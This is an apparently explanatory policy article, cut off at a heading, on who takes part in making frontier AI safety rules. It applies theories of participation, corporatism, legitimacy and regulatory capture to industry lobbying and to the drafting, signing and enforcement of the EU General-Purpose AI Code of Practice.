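# Who takes part in making frontier AI safety rules: developers, governments and the public

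## Participation, capture and legitimacy: the ideas needed to judge a process

Frontier AI safety rules set out what developers of the most capable AI models must do about their dangers, including which risks to test for, how to guard a model against theft, what to publish, and whom to notify after an accident. The rules may be statutes, codes of practice, technical standards, or unenforceable public pledges by companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, though each rule-making body sets its own threshold. Legislatures, expert working groups, company associations and diplomatic summits all produce such rules, and people who take part in one of these forums often have no place in the others.

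Regulators need developers' help to write safety rules for frontier AI. To require a test for dangerous capabilities, a regulator has to know how the models behave, what the tests cost and which safeguards hold up, and the companies hold most of that knowledge. They also bear the cost of complying, so they have the most to gain from weak rules. Rules written without the companies may be unworkable, but if the companies do the drafting, they may just describe what they already do. Regulatory capture is the bending of rules towards the interests of the firms they govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives AI as a prime example of an industry prone to it, because the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources.

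Industry also has more AI lobbyists than other groups. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count showing that industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, a year in which the number of such lobbyists rose by 120 per cent. One of the paper's interviewees said that industry accounted for 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. Both shares measure access, but they do not show who got what they wanted.

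### Admission and voice

Admission is the decision to let an actor into a process and the criterion for that decision, such as expertise, market share, an invitation or a lottery. Voice is the power an actor has once admitted, which ranges from none, for those who can only watch, through commenting, drafting and voting to a veto. An organiser can admit many actors without giving them any voice.

The classic scale of public participation comes from city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the final plan. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and she placed the vast majority of its local programmes on the fifth rung or below.

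| Rung | What citizens get | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full management of the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the deciding seats | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiation and trade-offs with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A few seats and the right to advise; officials still decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will use them | Tokenism |
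| 3. Informing | News of the plan, often late and with no channel for reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment of their complaints as a fault in themselves | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a committee that lends its name to a finished plan | Non-participation |

A planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, shows that people can have a formal say in a decision and still have little influence over it. Elected residents, most of whom went to three to five such meetings a week, spent an hour on where to put six small playgrounds. Half the neighbourhood was black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When several black representatives objected, the city official gave a long technical account of costs per square foot and available land. Most of the residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan.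 Observers from a federal agency could see that the same money would have paid for a fairer split, but the residents had nobody to check the official's figures for them.

The rung does not always determine the result. In Denver, planners on the same programme assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was consultation, the fourth rung, and it changed the plan because the officials were willing to listen, although nothing obliged them to.

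Arnstein warned that neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc, and that an accurate ladder might need 150 rungs. The ladder also needs to be read differently when the participant is a company. Arnstein wrote about people without power facing powerful officials, and for them each rung up was a gain. A frontier developer that negotiates the text of its own safety rule is on the sixth rung, but having that much influence over the rule is a reason to worry.

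Control of the agenda limits participants' say at every level of Arnstein's ladder of participation. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply Arnstein's criticism to consultations run by AI companies, because the company chooses which questions are open and keeps the right to judge whether the answers are feasible. In *Beyond the Façade*, an opinion essay, van Geuns (2025) argues that organisers count the stakeholders they consulted but lack a settled way to tell whether the input had any effect. His charge that participation in AI governance is mostly theatre goes further than his evidence, but his point about counting is sound, since attendance figures show only how many people were admitted.

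### Who speaks for whom: pluralism and corporatism

Rule-makers hear mostly from organisations, so it matters how an organisation comes to represent people. *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) describes two opposite arrangements. Under pluralism, any number of groups can form freely and compete within the same field. They decide for themselves what they stand for, and the state gives them no licence, subsidy or monopoly. Under corporatism, there are few organisations, one for each sector or occupation, and they do not compete. Membership is compulsory, in law or in practice. The state recognises, licenses or creates each organisation and gives it the sole right to represent its category. In exchange, the organisation accepts some control over its choice of leaders and its demands.

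Schmitter offered these as ideal types that no country matches exactly, and he tried to stop people using "corporatist" as an insult. His definition covered Sweden and Switzerland as well as authoritarian Portugal and Brazil, so he divided the category in two. In societal corporatism, associations gain their monopoly by absorbing or outlasting their rivals, and officials recognise them out of political necessity while elections and parties continue. In state corporatism, the government removes the rivals, sets up the approved body and keeps it dependent. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism*, describe the corporate bodies of twentieth-century dictatorships as transmission belts for the governing party.

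The distinction also applies to rules for AI. When an agency publishes a draft and takes comments from anyone, the procedure is pluralist in form. When a government asks one association to speak for all developers, or one approved society to speak for all scientists, it has moved some way towards corporatism. Pluralist theory assumes that taking part is easy and that rivals will form to balance a group with too much power. That assumption looks weak in a field where industry hires 85 per cent of the lobbyists. A corporatist arrangement can guarantee a seat to a group that would struggle to be heard in open competition, but groups without a seat depend entirely on whoever chooses the participants.

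### Three grounds for accepting a rule

A rule has legitimacy when the people it governs, including those who wanted a different rule, accept the authority behind it. In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for this acceptance. A rule has input legitimacy when it reflects what the governed want because they or their representatives helped make it. It has output legitimacy when it solves the problem. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how the process was run, including whether it was open, whether those who ran it were accountable, and whether they handled contributions competently and impartially.

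A small group of engineers could write an excellent testing standard in private, with strong output legitimacy and hardly any input. A ministry could collect ten thousand comments and read none of them, giving it wide input and very poor throughput. Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other, but that throughput works differently, because a well-run process adds little to a bad result, while a corrupt or biased one can discredit a good result and everyone who took part.

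The legitimacy of AI safety rules is hard to establish from their results, because the accidents they aim to prevent are rare or have never happened. A year without an accident proves little about whether a rule works, so disputes tend to return to who took part and how the process ran. Whether people accept a rule more readily when participation was wide and fair is a separate empirical question.

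### Influence and capture

Critics of almost every AI safety process say that industry has captured it. The word needs a test, and the most careful one comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. A claim of capture then has to establish three things:

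1. A statement of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A rule that suits an industry is therefore not proof of capture. Officials make mistakes, agencies drift from their mandates, and some rules that serve the public also serve companies. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the federal commission supervising the railways would satisfy the public while its supervision stayed almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged.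 Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways had captured their regulator. But it records only a prediction by an observer with a stake in the outcome, so it is not evidence of what the commission later did.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. The distinction matters because people who allege capture often demand abolition, which would leave the public worse off if the capture is weak. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

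New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is hard to identify. Even Carpenter and Moss's best example, the old US airline regulator, does not clearly meet it. They accept that their bar will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error. For AI, the first of the three requirements, identifying the public interest, is the hardest to meet. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they collected 14 distinct goals, from preventing harm to innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A rule that looks captured to someone who puts safety first may look balanced to someone who puts competition first, so anyone alleging capture has to say which goal they are judging the rule by.

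Groups outside industry can also capture a regulator. Carpenter and Moss mention labour unions and activists who value some outcome more than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, adds that advanced AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, universities, health care providers, banks and media companies. Any of them might press a regulator for protection and present it as a safety measure.

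Government capture is control by a government over a technical, civil-society or consultative body that is supposed to judge independently, such as a scientific panel or a standards committee. The same three-part test adapts well. The accuser should be able to state the independent judgement that the body owed, show that its conclusions moved towards what the government wanted, and trace the movement to something the government did, such as replacing members, threatening the budget or withholding a licence. A minister who openly overrules an adviser has not captured the adviser, because the decision was the minister's to make. The concept stops applying under state corporatism, because a body that the government set up to carry its line never had any independence to lose. Schmitter, who had studied such systems at first hand, wrote that officials kept them going by pre-empting issues, co-opting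 leaders, deliberately narrowing the circle of people whose views counted, and at intervals using repression.

The two kinds of capture can also reinforce each other. A government that wants a national champion and a company that wants light rules will often ask an expert body for the same answer, and the outcome alone will not show which of them brought it about.

### Routes of influence: what 17 interviews recorded

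Wei and colleagues, working with RAND, an American research organisation, produced the fullest catalogue of how AI companies influence policy, a list of 15 mechanisms. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and four interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most at the time.

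| Group | Mechanisms | Interviews that raised them, selected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction, such as stalling a committee | Advocacy 13; obstruction 1 |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door | Donations and gifts 4; threats 0 |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management, or selective disclosure; information overload | Agenda-setting 15; information management 9; overload 1 |
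| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Status 7 |
| Indirect capture | Influence through academics, private regulators such as auditors, public relations and the media | Academics 10 |

Agenda-setting means shaping what a debate is about before anyone decides anything. Interviewees described companies that told legislators any regulation would mean losing a race with China, steered attention towards particular uses of AI and away from the models themselves, and drew discussion into engineering detail that outsiders cannot follow. Voluntary schemes can also set the agenda. Once a developer publishes its own safety policy, legislators can use it as a template, and several experts feared that such policies were shaping legislation. The researchers also note that self-regulation can be useful and that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

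Advocacy is the most familiar form of industry influence and includes lobbying, private meetings, dinners and testimony at hearings. Trade associations do much of it, and officials tend to treat an association's position as the industry's consensus even when the association's largest members wrote it. The study reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

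The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and industry. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from requirements. Another recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, had gone to Microsoft, and that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The second story involves a hire and an extra seat but no change of policy, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is only a reason to look further. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI at the time, though some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

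Cultural capture is harder to identify, because it can happen without anyone intending anything improper. Officials lean towards the views of people they resemble, know socially or look up to. Of these influences, interviewees mentioned status most often. They described elected officials who wanted to be near a fashionable chief executive, and executives who dismissed critics outside industry as out of date. None thought that regulators had come to identify with AI companies in the way an earlier study had found in finance.

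The interviews contradict the common suspicion, drawn from the classic theory of capture, that large firms seek heavy regulation to keep out small rivals. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. One former congressional staffer described a subtler aim, in which a large company has its existing practice written into law, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

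The catalogue records what a few well-placed people believed in early 2024. It does not measure capture, so it is most useful as a list of places to look for it. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they asked only about harmful influence by companies. They also gave interviewees a list of mechanisms, which probably prompted them to mention some they would otherwise have left out. At the time, no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, and most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured.

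### Six questions for any process

These ideas reduce to six questions that apply equally to a parliament, a summit and a private meeting of companies.

1. Who admits? A legislature, a ministry, a host government and a club of developers have different reasons for letting people in, and whoever holds the list can also shorten it.
2. On what criterion? An open call, technical expertise, market share, an invitation and a lottery each produce a different room. A criterion that nobody has published is hard to challenge.
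3. With what voice? Watching, commenting, drafting, voting and vetoing are separate powers, and participants in the same process may hold different ones.
4. With what information and money? The residents of Providence lost for want of an adviser. Cohen and Suzor count access to independent information and the capacity to organise among the conditions for contesting a decision at all, and both cost money that companies have and most public-interest groups lack.
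5. Does the rule-maker owe reasons in reply? A US agency that puts a draft rule out for comment has to respond to the comments when it issues the final one. Without such a duty, contributors cannot tell whether anyone weighed their argument or even read it.
6. Can a loser appeal or refuse? Cohen and Suzor's remaining condition is a separation of powers, so that those who made a decision do not also judge the complaint against it. van Geuns wants more, including public boards with a veto over AI applications. The power to refuse already exists in one place. A developer that dislikes a voluntary code can decline to sign it, and the people who would live with the consequences have no equivalent.

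## The EU Code of Practice: about 1,000 participants and separate workshops for developers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", test the models, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties, because the Act itself gives little detail.

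The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models lack detail because of both politics and haste. When the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, ChatGPT did not exist and the proposal had no rules for these models. In November 2023, while legislators were negotiating such rules, the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of untested binding requirements. The final Act contains short duties and provides for a code to spell them out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that general-purpose AI entered the legislation so late that the provisions on it stayed underspecified, which left the Code's drafters much to decide.

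Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether it keeps its commitments. A developer that declines must still obey the Act. It has to report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also explain how those measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and it can expect more requests for information.

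About 1,000 people took part in writing the Code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of these developers at 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

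The law did not treat all participants equally. Under Article 56(3) of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models" and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code. A provider, under the Act, is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Civil society organisations, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". Because the article uses "may" throughout, the AI Office had no duty to invite anyone. The article also does not define how supporting differs from participating, and the AI Office had to work out a procedure that reflected these unequal roles.

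### From the call for participants to the approved text

On 30 July 2024 the European AI Office opened a public consultation, which drew more than 430 responses. On the same day it published a *Call for expression of interest* for those who wanted to help draft the code. Applicants had until 25 August, and the conditions differed by group.

| Group | What an applicant had to show | Meetings with the drafters |
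|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Existing or planned operations in the EU | Plenary, plus workshops for developers only |
| Companies building on those models, and industry associations | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and a legitimate interest | Plenary |
| Civil society and copyright holders' organisations | A presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and that they represented an affected group | Plenary |
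| Academics and independent experts | Relevant expertise; no EU presence needed | Plenary |

A developer could qualify with only serious plans for the European market, but a campaign group had to have a base in the EU already and show that it spoke for a wider constituency. The AI Office encouraged organisations without such a constituency to work through an organisation that had one. This gave representative bodies a slight privilege of the kind Schmitter associated with corporatism, although any number of them could qualify.

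The AI Office also appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who would write the text. It chose them from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered, based on their expertise, their ability to run such a process, and their freedom from financial or other interests that could affect their impartiality. They worked unpaid. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and risk management inside companies.

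The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its own account of the process from March 2025, gives most of the dates:

1. On 30 September 2024 nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary, which took place online.
2. On 23 October the chairs held their first workshop with developers, three weeks before they published a first draft on 14 November.
3. The chairs published a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. For each drafting round, participants could comment in online working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks, and developers had further workshops.
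4. The legal deadline of 2 May passed without a text. After more written and oral exchanges, the Commission published the final version on 10 July.
5. By 1 August, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had assessed the Code as adequate. Developers could now rely on it.

There were no votes at any stage. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground, but the chairs could write a rule that most participants opposed, and the call did not require the chairs to answer comments they rejected. The member states were still setting up their own AI authorities and mostly watched. The AI Office described itself as a facilitator, but it had more influence than that suggests because it picked the chairs, wrote the consultation questions and gave the chairs legal advice as they drafted.

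### Headcount and access

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. The numbers seem to support this. In November 2024 Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess of the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers made up around 4 per cent of all stakeholders and that the 13 chairs were too academic. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, went further and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

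Two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the same process in spring 2025 and concluded that the developers had the advantage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. It includes the report of Google's complaint and a count of the companies on the reported invitation list for the developer workshops. Fifteen of them, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

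Everyone else met the chairs in the plenary and its working groups. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. A participant from Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said there was no chat and people could respond to speakers only with emojis. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions. The AI Office had promised to make the developer workshops transparent to other participants, for instance by circulating minutes, but the same sources said no minutes arrived. Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. The Article 19 participant said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

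Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the findings. He said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office's own call contradicts the second statement, since it offered developers dedicated workshops in addition to their seats in the plenary. The call itself is evidence of this separate channel, whereas the complaints about emojis and missing minutes rest on what participants told a campaign group.

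The two sides reached opposite answers because Google and the IAPP commentary looked at who was admitted, while the campaigners looked at who had a voice. Forty companies among 1,000 participants would be outvoted if the body held votes, but 13 people decided the wording, so a participant's influence depended on the chance to explain a problem to them, hear their doubts and reply. Admitting more people also left each participant in the plenary less time to speak, while the developers' workshops stayed small. Google's complaint is stronger for the written rounds, in which developers' comments reached the chairs among hundreds of others. The 40 companies are 4 per cent of participants, but they would make up about a tenth of the nearly 400 approved organisations that Corporate Europe Observatory counts.

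Limited staff and information put civil society organisations at a further disadvantage. Many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. They had to apply for slots to speak about a document before they had seen it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

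Critics on both sides distrusted the consultants who supported the AI Office. The contract went to two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. The IAPP commentary warned that it would be a problem if outside firms screened stakeholders' submissions. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants did review or summarise written input, though nobody has shown that a consultant altered or left out a submission. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. Wavestone had received a partner award from Microsoft in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management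 whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought them politically problematic.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission was giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Their essay provides no documents to support the claim. If it is right, the other participants could not comment on the last changes because they had not seen them.

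### What changed between the drafts

The companies had better access, but that does not prove they changed the Code. The chairs published three drafts, and some of the lobbying between the second and third has leaked, so it is possible to check more closely whether the companies had an effect.

| Subject | Before the third draft | Third draft, March 2025 | On record as objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
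| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which developers had to assess | An optional risk "for potential consideration" | Google and Microsoft |
| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Google and Microsoft |
| Use of the model to infringe copyright | A prohibition | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technology companies in general |
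| Key performance indicators | Included in the second draft | Dropped, with sharper reporting commitments | No company named |

Google and Microsoft each wrote a paper asking, in identical wording, for discrimination to move to the optional list of risks. The chairs moved it in the third draft, so a developer had to consider the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The Article 19 participant objected that developers would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express their "great concern".

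By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that sequence does not yet prove capture, because both the public interest and the cause of the change are open to dispute. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions harm to fundamental rights, which gives one measure of the public interest. But the definition also refers to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, and the conditions in the third draft nearly repeat it. Because much simpler software can also discriminate, a chair uninfluenced by lobbying could have concluded that discrimination did not belong on the mandatory list, although a lawyer for a rights group could argue the opposite from the same article.

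Causation is even harder to establish. Google and Microsoft sent those papers to member-state governments, which did not write the Code. The request could have affected the text only if a government passed it on or the companies repeated it to the chairs, perhaps in the workshops whose minutes did not circulate. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, though both may have copied a trade association's draft. The chairs cannot easily clear this up because they signed confidentiality declarations that forbid them to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission.

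Something other than the leaked papers seems to have weakened the Code's treatment of fundamental rights as a whole. In the second draft the chairs had already split the risks into a mandatory list, which included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and a weaker list, which included risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The leaked papers respond to that draft, so they cannot explain the split. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris in February 2025, before the third draft appeared. The US government's letter against the Code became public at the end of April, so it is better evidence of pressure on the final version than on the third draft. By then the Commission had made competitiveness and lighter regulation its own policy, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had promised that the Code would add no "extra burden".

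Fundamental rights remained among the Commission's expectations after the third draft. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The other risks it named were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

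There is less evidence about external evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests the model. The IAPP commentary objected that third-party audits went beyond the Code's core purpose and traced the idea to the AI Office's consultation questions. An employee of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had resisted external evaluation, though far less than it resisted the copyright rules. Neither account links a company to a particular change of wording. The AI Office was still questioning developers about independent external evaluations in August 2026.

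Specific companies requested specific changes on discrimination and copyright, and the text then changed in the direction they wanted. This is evidence that they influenced the drafts on those two topics, but the drafts do not show who persuaded the chairs.

### The developers' case for a larger say

Padova and Thess defended the special treatment of developers. They argued that the Code is a legal instrument that developers must be able to carry out, and that the companies know how the technology works and how fast it changes. In their view, drafters who gave every opinion equal weight, including opinions with no technical basis, could produce a text that few developers would sign, and a voluntary code protects no one unless developers adopt it. Article 56(3) partly supports their argument, because it gives developers the stronger role but lets the AI Office decide how much stronger.

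The argument is convincing on feasibility, because the engineers who run the models know best how long a safety test takes or whether a security measure would stop a thief. It is much weaker on the choice of risks, because engineering expertise can't settle whether society should insist on protection from discrimination. It also doesn't justify withholding minutes. If a developer tells the chairs that a test is impossible, a university laboratory that has run the test should be able to see the claim and answer it.

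Companies have also been wrong about feasibility before. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once said it could not handle takedowns under Europe's right to erasure, and that it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They add that car makers repeatedly called new emission limits excessive and met them soon afterwards. These two examples are a reason to ask for evidence when companies say a rule is unworkable, though they don't show that every such claim is false.

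Developers had influence not only through their knowledge but also because they could refuse to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by Big Tech signatures, which made each refusal a bargaining tool. Civil society groups had no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but other groups stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that their presence lent the Code approval, but their absence might have made it weaker.

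Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more power than it was using. It could have adopted the Code, or even a stricter version, without the companies' signatures by giving it "general validity" across the Union, which would have made it the official measure of compliance for everyone. The Act also lets the Commission write common rules itself if a code fails. Using either power in mid-2025 would have meant a confrontation with the companies and with a US government already hostile to European digital rules.

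### Who signed, and what signatories have done since

The Commission named the first signatories on 1 August 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and Apple, which were both reportedly invited to the developer workshops, were not listed, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba,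 Baidu and DeepSeek.

A compliance newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), reported 29 signatories in February 2026, seven more than the September figure. Companies may withdraw at any time, but the Commission lists only those that agree to publication, so the drop does not by itself show that seven companies left.

Signatories have since gained their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. It began in February 2026 and deals with how to apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information on models' behaviour in real use could feed into risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. It says it will share changes to the text with the signatories for their consideration and invite them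 to sign the new version. It has made no equivalent promise to the other participants in the original drafting, so a process that began with about 1,000 people could continue with only the signatories, about two dozen companies.

Outsiders can take part in other ways, though none gives them direct input into the Code's text. An Advisory Forum covers the whole AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent commercial views. *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* (Verdict) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and new tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

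The nearest thing to an appeal against the Code was a complaint from a member of the European Parliament. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, and the member objected that the Code exempts them in some circumstances. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She can investigate the Commission's conduct and make recommendations but cannot rewrite the Code.

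### What enforcement changes

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce the duties that the Code spells out. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

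One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received these requests. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, called the earlier supervision "very cooperative" and thought the requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to be ready. Uuk reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

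These powers weaken developers' threat to reject the Code, because a company can no longer postpone scrutiny by rejecting it and may face more questions than one that signed. The powers could also narrow the gap between what developers and regulators know, which justified the developers' special access. In 2024 the chairs had to rely heavily on what companies told them about their own models. When the AI Office next reviews the Code, it should have documents, and perhaps test results, to check such statements against, but it will need enough staff to read them. By October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

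### The standards committees that come next

Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until there is a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, while a signatory to the Code has only a recognised way of demonstrating compliance, which the Commission can still find insufficient.

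CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, are expected to take on this work. In their working groups, a convenor prepares the drafts but has to secure consensus, whereas the Code's chairs could overrule participants and sometimes did. Requiring consensus protects a small organisation that manages to get a seat, but it also protects a large developer that wants to slow a rule down. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulatory instruments compared with earlier EU product rules, and that developers keep considerable discretion over how to interpret their duties.

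In the months after the Code's adoption, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so no committee had the task of writing one and there was no membership to compare with the Code's 4 per cent. CEN and CENELEC have working groups on AI, but these are preparing standards for the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. If the Commission does request a standard for general-purpose models, the Code's rules on who may take part will not carry over, and a group that won a place in the plenary in 2024 would have to seek a new one through a standards body.

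## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority: developers choosing developers

In Europe, a public body decided who could help write the Code. In the United States, frontier developers run their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which shares research and publishes guidance. Three of them are also planning a more powerful body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write standards for testing and auditing AI models. Developers already in the Forum decide which others can join, and developers may do the same in SAFA.

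### The Forum and its entry conditions

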